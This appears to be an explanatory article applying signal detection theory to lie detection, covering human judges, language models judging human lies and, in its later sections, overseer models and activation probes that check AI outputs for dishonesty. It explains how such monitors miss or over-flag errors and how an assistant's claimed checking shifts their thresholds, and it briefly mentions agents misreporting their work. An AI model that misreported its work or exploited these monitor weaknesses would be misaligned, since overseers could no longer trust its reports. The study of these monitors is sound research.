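Each person's average is based on nearly 400 judgments, so chance alone would produce a spread of about 2.5 points. Once the variance due to chance is subtracted, the true spread in judges' accuracy is at most 2.4 points, even allowing for rounding, while the other three figures hardly change.

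Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2023), in *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?*, found that differences between judges accounted for 12% of the variation in "lie" and "truth" answers and 46% of the variation in confidence, but less than 0.01% of the variation in accuracy. Some people are therefore consistently more confident than others without being more accurate.

### Honest faces and transparent liars

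Some senders look honest and others look dishonest, whether or not they are lying. Psychologists call this a difference in demeanour. Levine, Daiku and Masip report that Bond and DePaulo estimated that senders differ about seven times as much as judges do. Bower reports that judges believed liars with a credible demeanour more often than honest people without one.

In signal detection terms, an honest demeanour moves both of a sender's evidence curves to the left. Suppose judges have the average d′ and c, one sender looks honest enough to move his curves half a unit left, and another looks shifty enough to move his half a unit right.

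| Sender | Lies that judges catch | Truths that judges believe | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks honest | 29% | 78% | 0.23 |
| Looks shifty | 67% | 42% | 0.23 |

Judges are equally bad at telling lies from truths with the honest-looking man and the shifty-looking one. But if the experimenter asks the honest-looking man to tell the truth and the shifty-looking one to lie, judges will be right 73% of the time. If she swaps the instructions, they will be right 35% of the time. Calculating d′ from the combined answers does not solve the problem, because it gives 1.23 in the first case and −0.77 in the second. Levine calls senders "matched" when their manner fits whether they are lying or telling the truth, and "mismatched" when it does not. The effects of the two kinds on accuracy cancel out over many senders, but may not over a handful.

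Levine has also proposed that demeanour is not the whole story. In 2010 he suggested that judges beat chance only because a few liars are transparent, meaning that nearly anyone can see through them. A simple calculation shows how many it would take. Suppose that judges catch every transparent liar and guess about everyone else, saying "lie" at the same rate to honest senders and to the remaining liars. If t is the share of liars who are transparent, then

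H = t + (1 − t)F

t = (H − F)/(1 − F)

Bond and DePaulo's 2006 averages, a hit rate of 47.6% and a false-alarm rate of 38.7%, give a t of 0.145, or about one in seven. If that proportion of liars were transparent, judges who could not read anyone else would still reach the familiar 54% accuracy.

An average d′ of 0.23 could mean that every lie is slightly detectable or that a few lies are obvious. If a few lies are obvious, a judge who accused only these transparent liars would make no false accusations and would be right about 57% of messages when half were lies. If every lie is slightly detectable, such a strict threshold would lower her accuracy. Confidence ratings could help distinguish the two possibilities, because judges' most confident accusations should nearly always be correct if transparent liars exist and judges recognize them.

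### Measuring d′ for the sender

Researchers can also calculate d′ and c for each sender, as Wright and colleagues did in their competitive game. The formulas are the same, but the two rates come from the other players' answers about one sender. His d′ measures how easily others can tell when he is lying, so a good liar has a low d′. His c measures his demeanour, meaning how readily people believe him whether or not he is lying.

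The senders' average d′ was 0.27 (SD = 0.51). As judges, the same people averaged 0.24 (SD = 0.42). The average c was 0.097 for senders and −0.086 for judges. These two c averages should nearly agree because they come from the same answers, so the sender figure probably has the opposite sign convention.

Players who were better at detecting lies were also harder to read when they lied. The correlation between the two values of d′ was −.348. Wright and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a "deception-general" ability that helps people to lie and to detect lies. With 51 players, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.08 to −.57, so the link could be strong or negligible. Wright and colleagues say they have replicated the correlation, but Levine found no evidence of such an ability in a 2016 experiment with a similar design.

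Chance also makes the players look more different than they are. Most players' d′ was calculated from 40 or 80 answers, so it would have a standard deviation of about 0.40 or 0.28 even if everyone had the same ability. Much of the spread among judges, and a good part of the spread among senders, could therefore be chance. Usually four people judged each statement, so a single badly told lie could also produce four hits and make its sender look easy to read.

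Researchers need several lies and several truths from each sender to tell whether some people are transparent or only some messages are. Volz and colleagues analysed more than 45,000 judgments of this kind and did not find support for the claim that accuracy depends on the sender. The same sender's lies and truths differed in how easy they were to judge. This fits the demeanour account, in which judges believe an honest-looking person's lies as well as his truths, and it counts against the idea that some people are easy to read in general. One obvious lie may be a poor predictor of how well the same person will tell the next.

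### Why a study needs many senders

Demeanour and single bad performances average out only if a study includes enough senders. To see how many are needed, Levine, Daiku and Masip simulated thousands of smaller experiments by drawing judges and senders at random from their data. The next table shows how much average accuracy varied between simulated experiments of 1,000 judgments each. The last column, calculated from the standard deviations, gives the number of independent judgments that would give the same precision.

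| Senders | Judges | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Equivalent independent judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 6.0 | 70 |
| 2 | 500 | 4.4 | 130 |
| 5 | 200 | 3.0 | 280 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.4 | 430 |
| 20 | 50 | 2.1 | 560 |
| 50 | 20 | 1.8 | 760 |

A thousand people judging one sender provide about as much information about accuracy in general as 70 independent judgments. Most of them repeat what the others have already shown about that one sender. If senders' detectability has a standard deviation of σ, and J judges each assess one message from each of S senders, the variance of the study's average accuracy is roughly

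σ²/S + p(1 − p)/(S × J)

Recruiting more judges shrinks only the second term. With σ at 6 percentage points, the formula matches every row of the table to within about 0.2 points. The actual problem is probably worse than in the simulations, because in half of them the researchers drew senders separately for each judge, which they acknowledge reduces the differences between senders.

Experiments with one judgment per judge can include many senders but usually produce too few judgments. Levine, Daiku and Masip estimate that about 40% of the studies in one 2017 meta-analysis had this design. If 50 interviewers each judge one person, the study yields 50 judgments, and chance alone gives its average accuracy a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. Levine and colleagues advise researchers to collect at least 500 judgments, and suggest 20 senders and 50 judges as a reasonable minimum for keeping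 measured accuracy within 10 points of the true average.

This advice concerns accuracy. A study of bias needs many judges as well, because judges differed slightly more than senders in their share of "truth" answers. For example, an experimenter who wanted to know whether investigators lean towards "lie" could not make up for having few investigators by showing them more suspects.

### One model for judges and messages

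Researchers usually calculate a score for each judge and then run a t-test on the average. This treats the judges as a sample but the messages as the only ones of interest. The mixed model that Zloteanu and Vuorre recommend treats both as samples.

The model is a probit regression. Like any regression it adds up the effects of several predictors, but it treats the total as a z value and converts it into a probability with Φ. Its data have one row for each answer, which records whether the judge said "lie" and whether the message was a lie. Let x be ½ for a lie and −½ for a truth. For an average judge and an average message,

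probability of answering "lie" = Φ(−c + d′x)

Setting x to ½ for lies gives the hit rate, Φ(d′/2 − c), and setting it to −½ for truths gives the false-alarm rate, Φ(−d′/2 − c). The intercept of the regression is therefore −c, and its slope is d′. This coding places the intercept halfway between lies and truths, as the definition of c requires.

The next step is to let judges and messages differ:

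probability of answering "lie" = Φ(−(c + c_judge + c_message) + (d′ + d_judge)x)

c_judge is positive for a judge who is more reluctant than average to say "lie", and c_message is positive for a message that sounds more honest than average. d_judge is positive for a judge who tells lies from truths better than average. The model assumes that each of these terms is normally distributed around zero, and estimates its spread along with c and d′.

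Zloteanu and Vuorre apply the model to their synthetic data on 106 judges, who all assessed the same 20 lies and 20 truths. Their notebook gives a standard deviation of 0.13 for judges' criteria and 0.58 for messages. An average judge would say "lie" to 39% of average messages. This figure rises to 62% for messages one standard deviation more suspicious than average and falls to 20% for messages one standard deviation less suspicious. A judge whose criterion is one standard deviation below average would say "lie" to only 44% of average messages.

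The notebook also gives a standard deviation of 0.34 for judges' d′, or about 7 percentage points of accuracy, far more than Bond and DePaulo found. This is weak evidence of real differences in ability, since the data are synthetic and combine judges from three training conditions, but it does illustrate how the model adjusts for luck. Judge p004, the best of the three in the earlier example, had a d′ of 1.16 based on her 40 answers alone. Luck alone would make such estimates vary with a standard deviation of at least 0.4. That is larger than the estimated spread of true ability, so the model should treat more than half of her apparent advantage as luck.

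The average c is 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.47, so the judges lean towards "truth". The average d′ is almost exactly zero in all the analyses, but the apparent precision of that estimate varies greatly between them.

| Analysis | d′ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| t-test on percentage correct, converted to d′ | −0.005 | −0.09 to 0.08 |
| t-test on each judge's d′ | 0.007 | −0.09 to 0.10 |
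| Mixed model without message effects | 0.000 | −0.09 to 0.10 |
| Mixed model with message effects | 0.004 | −0.35 to 0.38 |

In the first analysis, judges were right 49.9% of the time, with an interval from 48.2% to 51.6%. The full model's interval is about four times as wide and easily includes the usual d′ of 0.23. A researcher who saw only the first result would rule out that value and conclude that people cannot detect lies. Switching to d′ does not change the precision, and switching to a mixed model changes it only if the model includes the messages.

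The width of the interval follows almost entirely from the number of messages. If messages vary with a standard deviation of 0.58, the difference between the averages of 20 lies and 20 truths has a standard error of

0.58 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 0.18

Two standard errors on either side of zero give an interval from about −0.37 to 0.37, close to the model's own interval. By this calculation, recruiting more judges would barely improve precision, although Zloteanu and Vuorre suggest it because longer sessions would tire people. Even with unlimited judges, a study would need about 94 messages for a d′ of 0.24 to be twice its standard error. Researchers could show each judge a different selection from a large pool, since the model does not require everyone to judge the same messages.

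The narrow intervals in the table are correct for how well people like these judges can discriminate between these particular 40 messages, but researchers usually want to know about lies in general. For that purpose, Bond and DePaulo's 2006 review is much more useful than any single experiment because it covers 6,651 messages. If those messages varied as much as the ones in the example, they would add only about 0.014 to the standard error of the review's average d′.

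Comparisons between groups need fewer messages when both groups judge the same ones. In the example, d′ was −0.22 (−0.67 to 0.21) for judges without training and 0.08 (−0.34 to 0.50) for judges who received sham training. The interval for the difference of 0.30 is narrower than either group's interval, from 0.04 to 0.56, because a misleading message affects both groups and its effect largely cancels out. The model assumes that training helps equally with every message. If it helps with some lies and not others, this interval is also too narrow.

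A model with only one effect for each message cannot separate how honest the content seems from how honest the person delivering it seems. Researchers could add two effects for each sender, one on the intercept for demeanour and one on the slope for transparency. To estimate both, they would need several lies and several truths from every sender, but most collections of recordings have too few.

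## Language models as judges of human lies

A few answers from each person are hardly enough to measure how well any one judge detects lies. A language model can judge thousands of statements, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate are much easier to estimate. Models' thresholds for calling a statement a lie have been far more extreme than people's, and far easier to shift.

### Early models that believed nearly everything

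Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, had people and language models judge whether texts were honest. People were right 50–53% of the time and called 59–64% of the texts true. The models (GPT-3.5, an early GPT-4 and Google's Bard, all now obsolete) called 67–99% of them true. GPT-4 also did not flag possible deception when it wasn't asked about honesty, much as truth-default theory predicts for people.

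*Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) lists the models' separate rates for three prompts, which are the instructions that come with each text. The figures pool the three models, and about half of the texts were lies. The last two columns are calculations from the published rates.

| Prompt | Truths correct | Lies correct | d′ (calculated) | c (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
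| Neutral question | 99.8% | 1.1% | 0.50 | 2.56 |
| Mentions that the text might be deceptive | 98.8% | 4.5% | 0.55 | 1.97 |
| States that half of the texts are lies | 78.0% | 44.7% | 0.64 | 0.45 |

Telling the models how common lies were lowered c by about two units but barely changed d′. Their overall score rose from 51% to 61%. An unbiased judge with a d′ of 0.50 would score 60%, so truth bias had hidden most of these models' discrimination, which it does not do for the average human judge. But the first two values of d′ are imprecise. With the neutral prompt, the models labeled only about one truth in 400 and one lie in 95 as lies.

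### Reasoning models and hotel reviews

Barkett and colleagues then tested eight newer models on 200 hotel reviews, half of them invented. They asked whether reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, are less truth-biased than others. The next table averages the results for their six main models over the same three kinds of prompt.

| Model | Reasoning? | Truths correct | Lies correct | Overall | d′ (calculated) | c (calculated) |
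|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Yes | 74% | 65% | 70% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 98% | 16% | 57% | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 59% | 69% | 64% | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | 76% | 42% | 59% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 85% | 28% | 57% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 58% | 47% | 52% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

By overall score, o3 is the best judge and GPT-4.1 is mediocre, but their sensitivity (d′) is about equal. Nearly all of the 13-point gap in overall score comes from GPT-4.1's bias against answering "lie". DeepSeek V3 has one of the lowest truth biases in the study, but it can hardly tell invented reviews from real ones.

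The d′ estimate for GPT-4.1 is less certain than the one for o3. With the neutral prompt, GPT-4.1 accused one of 100 honest reviewers of lying, and a second false accusation would have cut its d′ from 1.0 to 0.8. At such an extreme threshold, d′ also depends heavily on the assumption that lies and truths vary equally in how deceptive they seem.

A strict threshold describes GPT-4.1's results without assuming a motive. Barkett and colleagues interpret them as sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, but the prompts asked for a verdict without expressing an opinion, so the model had no opinion to agree with.

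On average, the reasoning models called 59% of reviews true, compared with 71% for the other models. DeepSeek's models reversed this pattern, with the reasoning model R1 much more truth-biased than V3. Another reasoning model, o4-mini, caught only 7% of lies with the neutral prompt and 32% when the prompt stated the base rate. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that reasoning reduces truth bias.

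The reviews come from a collection published in 2011, so the models may have been trained on them and their labels. Barkett and colleagues consider the effect too small to matter but did not test this. If they are wrong, the values of d′ are too high.

### Suspicion of accused cheaters

Models do not always lean towards "truth", but Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, did on one set of messages. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies with the model. It did best on people's true and false descriptions of their feelings about friends, judging just under 58% correctly. According to the paper's preprint, it called 71.7% of these messages true. If half were lies, it judged about 79% of truths and 36% of lies correctly, which gives a calculated d′ of 0.45 and a c of 0.6.

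When the same model assessed people who denied cheating, it called more than three quarters of them liars. In one set of interviews that people judge with over 70% accuracy, it did worse than chance, and its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the share of lies was similar to that in everyday life. If a tenth of the interviewees were lying, the model must have accused at least 82% of the honest ones to score that low, whereas calling everyone honest would have scored 90%.

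Michigan State University (2025) describes the research as involving over 19,000 AI participants. These were personas, such as an FBI agent or an undergraduate, that a single model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was told to adopt. The choice of persona made no meaningful difference to accuracy or bias. The participants are therefore closer to one judge answering many times than to 19,000 judges. Adding more would make the estimate for Gemini 1.5 Flash more precise but would provide no information about other models.

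### Giving models a theory of deception

Personas may have had little effect because they don't tell a model how to decide, which a theory of deception might do. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave four models the core principles of seven theories, one theory at a time. In half of the runs, they also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program selected six passages from the theory's main publications to fit the statement being judged.

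GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash are newer. The models judged 700 texts from five collections: hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and two sets of interviews about cheating in a trivia game. Levine's own truth-default theory was one of the seven, but he did not help build the systems or calculate the results.

The theories changed how often the models labeled texts true much more than they changed accuracy. The models labeled 88% of the texts true with truth-default theory, but only 32% with the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details that others could check. Overall accuracy ranged from 51% to 59%. Because 41% of the texts were lies, labeling every text true would have been 59.4% accurate, higher than the models achieved with any theory.

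Truth-default theory had the second-highest accuracy, 57.9%, because it leaned toward belief and most of the texts were true. Across all the texts, the models using it caught 13% of lies and believed 89% of truths, which gives a d′ of only 0.07. With the verifiability approach, they caught 78% of lies and believed 39% of truths, for a d′ of 0.51. These totals mix collections with very different thresholds and shares of lies, so they don't establish that the verifiability approach improved discrimination.

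Half of the hotel reviews were lies, so they allow a fairer comparison. The next table shows the runs in which models received only the theory's principles.

| Theory | Truths correct | Lies correct | Overall | d′ (calculated) | c (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-default theory | 99.8% | 3.5% | 51.6% | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Interpersonal deception theory | 99.0% | 15.8% | 57.4% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
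| Information manipulation theory | 98.8% | 14.0% | 56.4% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Ekman's leakage approach | 96.0% | 30.0% | 63.0% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Four-factor theory | 93.2% | 27.8% | 60.5% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Verifiability approach | 79.0% | 64.8% | 71.9% | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Details and complications | 71.0% | 70.2% | 70.6% | 1.1 | 0.0 |

The models discriminated about equally well with every theory, although their scores ranged from 52% to 72%. In the other collections, too, d′ depended more on the kind of text than on the theory. It was 0.1 to 0.2 for opinions about friends and 0.3 to 0.7 for court testimony. But the criterion varied widely with the theory, from 1.4 with truth-default theory to −0.9 with the verifiability approach for opinions about friends, and from 0.9 to −0.6 for testimony.

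In the non-interactive cheating interviews, 94 of 112 students were honest. The models scored 74% with truth-default theory and 32% with the verifiability approach, but d′ was close to zero with both.

Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gives a model a decision rule when the text offers little evidence. The theories they chose make this plausible. Truth-default theory emphasises that most communication is honest, which is a reason to answer "truth" to almost anything. The verifiability approach focuses on checkable details, which a short text may lack even when it is honest.

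Adding the retrieved passages left average accuracy unchanged, at about 54.5%. With the verifiability approach, the models answered "lie" even more often in four of the five collections when given the passages. For opinions about friends, the share of "truth" answers fell from 18% to 12%. In the fifth collection, the interactive cheating interviews, the share of "truth" answers rose from 50% to 53%. On hotel reviews, the passages slightly lowered the calculated d′ for six of the seven theories, and the average across all seven fell from 1.1 to 0.9.

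No run left out the theory entirely, so the results compare the theories with one another but not with an ordinary prompt. The main tables also pool the four models, which makes it hard to tell how much the newer ones have improved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate but also the most truth-biased. Because most texts were true, some or all of its advantage could come from that bias.

### The cues that models cite

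Labelled examples can improve discrimination more than theories do. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 on three roughly balanced collections: 121 clips of trial testimony, 320 videos about friends and 1,600 hotel reviews. They report overall accuracy, from which we can calculate a minimum d′.

With a few labelled examples in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 79.6% on trial transcripts (implying a d′ of at least 1.7), 55.7% on transcripts about friends (at least 0.3) and 74.5% on reviews (at least 1.3). After further training on other reviews from the same collection, Llama 3.1 scored 92.3% on reviews, implying a d′ of at least 2.8. That training may have taught it the habits of the people who wrote these fake reviews, which may be useless for judging other lies.

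Miah and colleagues also asked the models to explain their answers and counted how often the models were right when they cited a particular cue. When the explanations mentioned specific detail, accuracy ranged from 58% to 86%, depending on the model and the collection. The models usually treated detail as a sign of honesty and its absence as a sign of lying.

Llama 3.1's explanations for 86 hotel reviews show how this rule led to errors. The model called 67 reviews deceptive because they lacked detail, but 13 of these were honest. It called 19 truthful because they were specific, but 7 of these were fake. In this small sample, it caught 89% of the fake reviews but misclassified 52% of the honest ones, for a calculated d′ of 1.2 and a c of −0.6. Detail helped distinguish honest reviews from fake ones, but the model required too much of it before calling a review truthful.

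Vagueness was a worse guide in casual speech than in trial clips. Llama 3.1 cited it for 16 statements about friends and called all of them lies, although 11 were true. It also cited vagueness for 14 trial clips and judged 11 of them correctly. In one honest account from casual speech, the speaker referred to "that whole reason" without saying what it was, as people often do in conversation.

Models also treated hesitation and filler words such as "um" as signs of lying. Llama 3.1 was right 84% of the time when it cited them in trial clips and 61% of the time in statements about friends. GPT-4o mentioned them only four times in total.

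These percentages are weaker evidence about cues than they seem. If a model answers "lie" whenever it detects a cue, its accuracy for that cue is the share of liars among the people who showed it. To find out whether the cue helps, researchers also need to know how often honest people show it. The explanations also may not reveal what drove the verdicts, because the models gave their reasons after their verdicts. All three language models performed worse on the trial clips when asked for reasons.

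Video added little for the general-purpose models that could process it. On video without a transcript, LLaVA-NeXT-Video scored 52% on trials and 50% on statements about friends, whereas a smaller network trained for the task scored 82% on trials. In one clip, LLaVA-NeXT-Video labeled hand gestures as minimal where human annotators had recorded complex hand movements. Miah and colleagues attribute such errors partly to how few frames these models process.

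### People who receive a model's verdict

When a person makes the final decision, a model's verdict may be only one piece of evidence. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, gave 373 people ten accounts each of experiences such as surgery, car accidents and missed deadlines. Half the accounts contained lies. Each account came with a verdict from a fictitious AI system that was right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other. The verdict appeared on a scale from "lie" to "truth", with confident verdicts near the ends, and participants answered on the same scale.

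Participants with the accurate AI discriminated much better than those with the inaccurate one, with an AUC of 0.76 compared with 0.57. Under the equal-variance model, these AUCs correspond to d′ values of about 1.0 and 0.25.

They still did worse than the accurate AI alone, which had an AUC of 0.90 and a corresponding d′ of 1.8. People have little to add to such a system. If a person's own evidence has a d′ of 0.24 and is independent of the AI's, the best way of combining the two gives

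combined d′ = √(1.8² + 0.24²) ≈ 1.82

Participants therefore lost nearly half of the available discrimination by giving the AI too little weight. When the AI was inaccurate (AUC = 0.54), they did slightly better than it did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues stress that people moved further from the AI's verdict when the AI was more confident, especially when the verdict was "lie". The scale itself produces part of this pattern, because someone who ignored the AI and always chose the midpoint would also be furthest from its most confident verdicts. Adding the average movement to the middle of each confidence range gives participants' approximate final ratings, from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly true).

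| AI's confidence | Accurate AI: "lie" | Accurate AI: "truth" | Inaccurate AI: "lie" | Inaccurate AI: "truth" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indecisive | 53 | 63 | 51 | 61 |
| Poorly confident | 47 | 69 | 51 | 65 |
| Moderately confident | 40 | 71 | 47 | 64 |
| Confident | 41 | 76 | 43 | 72 |
| Very confident | 31 | 80 | 45 | 72 |

In both groups, very confident accusations made participants more suspicious than indecisive ones did. Participants discounted these accusations heavily but did not ignore them or react against them. Those who thought they were better than the AI at detecting lies moved further from its verdicts (correlation of 0.34).

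Participants also leaned towards "truth". They moved the AI's accusations an average of 19 points towards "truth" on the 100-point scale, but its verdicts of honesty only 5 points towards "lie". Across both kinds of verdict, they rated accounts an average of about 7 points more honest than the AI did, whether or not the AI was accurate. The AI's accuracy therefore affected how well participants told lies from truths, but not their overall lean.

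The experiment had no group without advice, so it cannot show whether receiving any verdict changes the threshold. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by von Schenk and others that included one. People without an algorithm were less willing to accuse others, and those who chose to see its predictions were more likely to follow an accusation than those who saw them automatically. In an earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere, an algorithm classified 69% of statements correctly on its own, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule its verdicts.

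## Automated graders of AI honesty

Researchers and developers also use automated graders to judge the output of AI systems. A grader might check whether an agent reported its work truthfully, or whether a chatbot contradicted something it had correctly stated earlier. The signal here is a dishonest output, and flagging an output corresponds to answering "lie".

Some graders give only a verdict. Others give a score, such as an estimated probability of lying, and someone has to choose the cutoff for flagging a response as a lie.

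### Overseers that reject correct work

Organisations increasingly use one language model to check another's work. The checking model, called the overseer, often sees the first model's account of how it reached its answer, and a persuasive account might make the overseer gullible. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 19 tasks in which a user wanted a restaurant that met several criteria, such as low prices, good food and good service. An assistant recommended either a restaurant that met them all or one that violated exactly one. The overseer also saw excerpts from real customer reviews, and if the restaurant violated a criterion, at least one excerpt revealed it. The overseer then accepted or rejected the recommendation.

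The assistant's account had four levels of claimed checking: none, a four-step summary, a detailed walk through every criterion, and the same walk-through with an added claim to have rechecked one criterion. When the recommendation was flawed, that criterion was the one the restaurant violated, so the claim was false. In half the conditions, each review carried a label naming the restaurant it described. Five overseers judged every combination three times, producing 4,551 usable judgments. The table pools the overseers' judgments from the conditions without labels, with a flawed recommendation as the signal.

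| Claimed checking | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Summary | 0.75 | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 0.70 | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with a recheck | 0.70 | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The overseers caught nearly every flawed recommendation, however much checking the assistant claimed to have done. But they rejected more correct recommendations as it claimed more checking. Across all conditions, each step up in claimed checking multiplied the odds of such a false alarm by 1.44. The longest account caused no more false alarms than the detailed one, so length alone does not explain the effect.

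Most of the change came from three overseers, all open-weight models. The next table gives their false-alarm rates with no account and with the fullest account.

| Overseer | No labels, no account | No labels, fullest account | Labels, no account | Labels, fullest account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

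The other two overseers were Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Without labels, their false-alarm rates rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, and neither had a reliable trend with or without labels. Both models come from Anthropic, so the experiment can't show whether size, training or something else made them steadier.

Labelling the reviews removed part of the problem. Without labels, the overseers attributed about 60% of their false alarms to being unable to tell which restaurant a review described. They no longer gave that explanation once the reviews were labelled, but false alarms still rose with the amount of claimed checking. This was partly because some overseers rejected a restaurant whenever no review confirmed that it met a criterion.

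Asking overseers for their confidence would not have identified the worst one, Qwen. Its average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Gemma's average was 15.7 points lower for wrong rejections than for correct acceptances.

When half the recommendations were flawed, providing a detailed account instead of none lowered the miss rate from 1.4% to zero but raised the false-alarm rate by 21 percentage points. Chen and colleagues calculate that the detailed account is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. This ratio rises as errors become rarer, reaching about 285 if one recommendation in 20 is flawed.

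The flawed recommendations were planted errors rather than lies. The overseers judged whether a recommendation was correct, and an assistant that made an honest mistake would have looked the same to them as one that knew its recommendation was wrong. They could also always see the evidence against each flawed recommendation, which is seldom true when an AI system conceals something.

### When a grader misses nothing

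Chen and colleagues attribute the whole fall in accuracy to a shift in the criterion, because the pooled d′ did not fall. Their d′ values cannot support this conclusion, since they depend on the correction applied to a hit rate of 100%.

The overseers missed four of about 285 flawed recommendations when they saw no account and none when they saw the fullest account. With no misses, the log-linear correction sets z(H) at 2.92, which gives the d′ of 2.68. A single miss would have lowered d′ to about 2.3. If the overseers had judged ten times as many recommendations without a miss, the same formula would have given about 3.3. The estimate therefore depends on how many recommendations the overseers judged as well as how well they discriminated.

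The results for single overseers are even harder to interpret. Each overseer judged 57 flawed recommendations at each level of claimed checking, so a perfect record gives a z(H) of 2.38. Qwen's published criteria imply that it caught every flawed recommendation both with no account of checking and with the fullest account. But its z(F) rose from 0.20 to 1.72 between those two levels, so its calculated d′ fell from 2.19 to 0.67. This conflicts with Chen and colleagues' statement that d′ did not collapse where false alarms rose.

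It doesn't prove that Qwen became a worse judge either. If only its threshold had moved, z(H) would have risen by as much as z(F), for example from 2.4 to 3.9. Its hit rate would then have gone from 99.2% to 99.995%, a change too small to detect in 57 judgments. There is better evidence that the overseers were still finding the real errors. In 98% of the cases where they rejected a flawed recommendation, they named the criterion it violated, and this share did not fall as the accounts grew more detailed. Researchers could measure d′ and c separately in an experiment with subtler errors that overseers would catch about 80% of the time.

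### A lenient grader

Not every grader is too strict. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on science answers he constructed so that the right verdicts were certain. Each answer included some of the ten claims on a checklist. Where a claim was missing, the answer often had a sentence that made a different point about the same subject. Haiku had to mark each claim as present or absent.

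In the 180 answers for which it returned usable verdicts, Haiku accepted 10.4% of the absent claims and rejected 0.1% of the present ones. If an absent claim is the signal, its hit rate is 89.6% and its false-alarm rate is 0.1%, which gives a calculated d′ of about 4.4 and a c of 0.9. Haiku discriminated very well but leaned clearly towards acceptance, and it overscored answers by an average of 0.46 points out of ten. The d′ is imprecise because the false-alarm rate reflects a single wrong rejection among roughly 1,000 present claims.

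Haiku's overall error rate of 4.7% doesn't show how one-sided its mistakes were, or that five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. Someone who knew this could rewrite those five items before considering a different grader.

Zhu also examined reliability statistics, which some evaluators use because they can be calculated without knowing the correct verdicts. One of these, KR-20, measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.522 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect grader would have looked no more reliable than Haiku. In simulations with Haiku's error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. Calculating a grader's hit rate and false-alarm rate requires information beyond its own verdicts, such as the correct verdicts for the same answers.

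The difference between Haiku and the overseers may come from their instructions. Chen and colleagues told the overseers that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims, whereas Haiku only had to find claims in a text. Neither experiment supports a general rule that language models are lenient or harsh graders.

### Moving a grader's threshold

A grader that is too biased toward one verdict needs a different threshold, but it may be difficult to change the threshold without also changing how well the grader tells honest answers from deceptive ones. One setting that might do this is temperature, which controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. The model nearly always picks the most probable word at a low temperature and picks less probable words more often as the temperature rises.

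Cacioli tested whether temperature works like the rewards psychologists use to move a person's threshold. The signal was again a correct answer. The probability a model assigned to its answer, sorted into 20 levels, served as a confidence rating.

Temperature changed discrimination as well as the criterion. From the lowest to the highest of seven temperatures, AUC rose by 0.07 to 0.15, depending on the model and the set of questions. On trivia questions, the AUC of one version of Llama 3 rose from 0.75 to 0.86, while the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 59% to 34%. The higher temperature changed the answers themselves and spread out their probabilities, which made right and wrong answers easier to separate without giving the model more knowledge. By contrast, a person given new rewards still judges the same statements.

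Instructions to be more or less cautious didn't shift the criterion without affecting discrimination either. A cautious prompt moved the criterion by at most 0.11 and reduced discrimination by 0.11 to 0.25 on the d_a scale, which allows for unequal variance. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) makes the same point about graders that compare two answers. A stricter prompt may reduce false preferences by moving the threshold, harming discrimination or both, so a claim that discrimination is unchanged has to be tested separately.

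Prompts can still help, as they did when early models learned from the prompt how common lies were. But anyone who rewrites a prompt has to measure both rates again. If a grader outputs a score, the threshold is easy to change because it is a number that a person applies after the grader has finished.

### A high AUC with few lies caught

Many score-based detectors use a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, rather than the text itself. Researchers collect activations from honest and dishonest outputs and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. The probe may detect dishonesty that is not evident from the text.

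Researchers usually report a probe's AUC. But a detector that monitors every output of a widely used system must have a very low false-alarm rate, because nearly all outputs may be honest. The table shows the hit rates that an AUC implies if honest and dishonest scores are normally distributed with equal variance.

| AUC | d′ | Hit rate at 1% false alarms | Hit rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
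| 0.75 | 0.95 | 9% | 24% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 30% | 57% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 50% | 75% |
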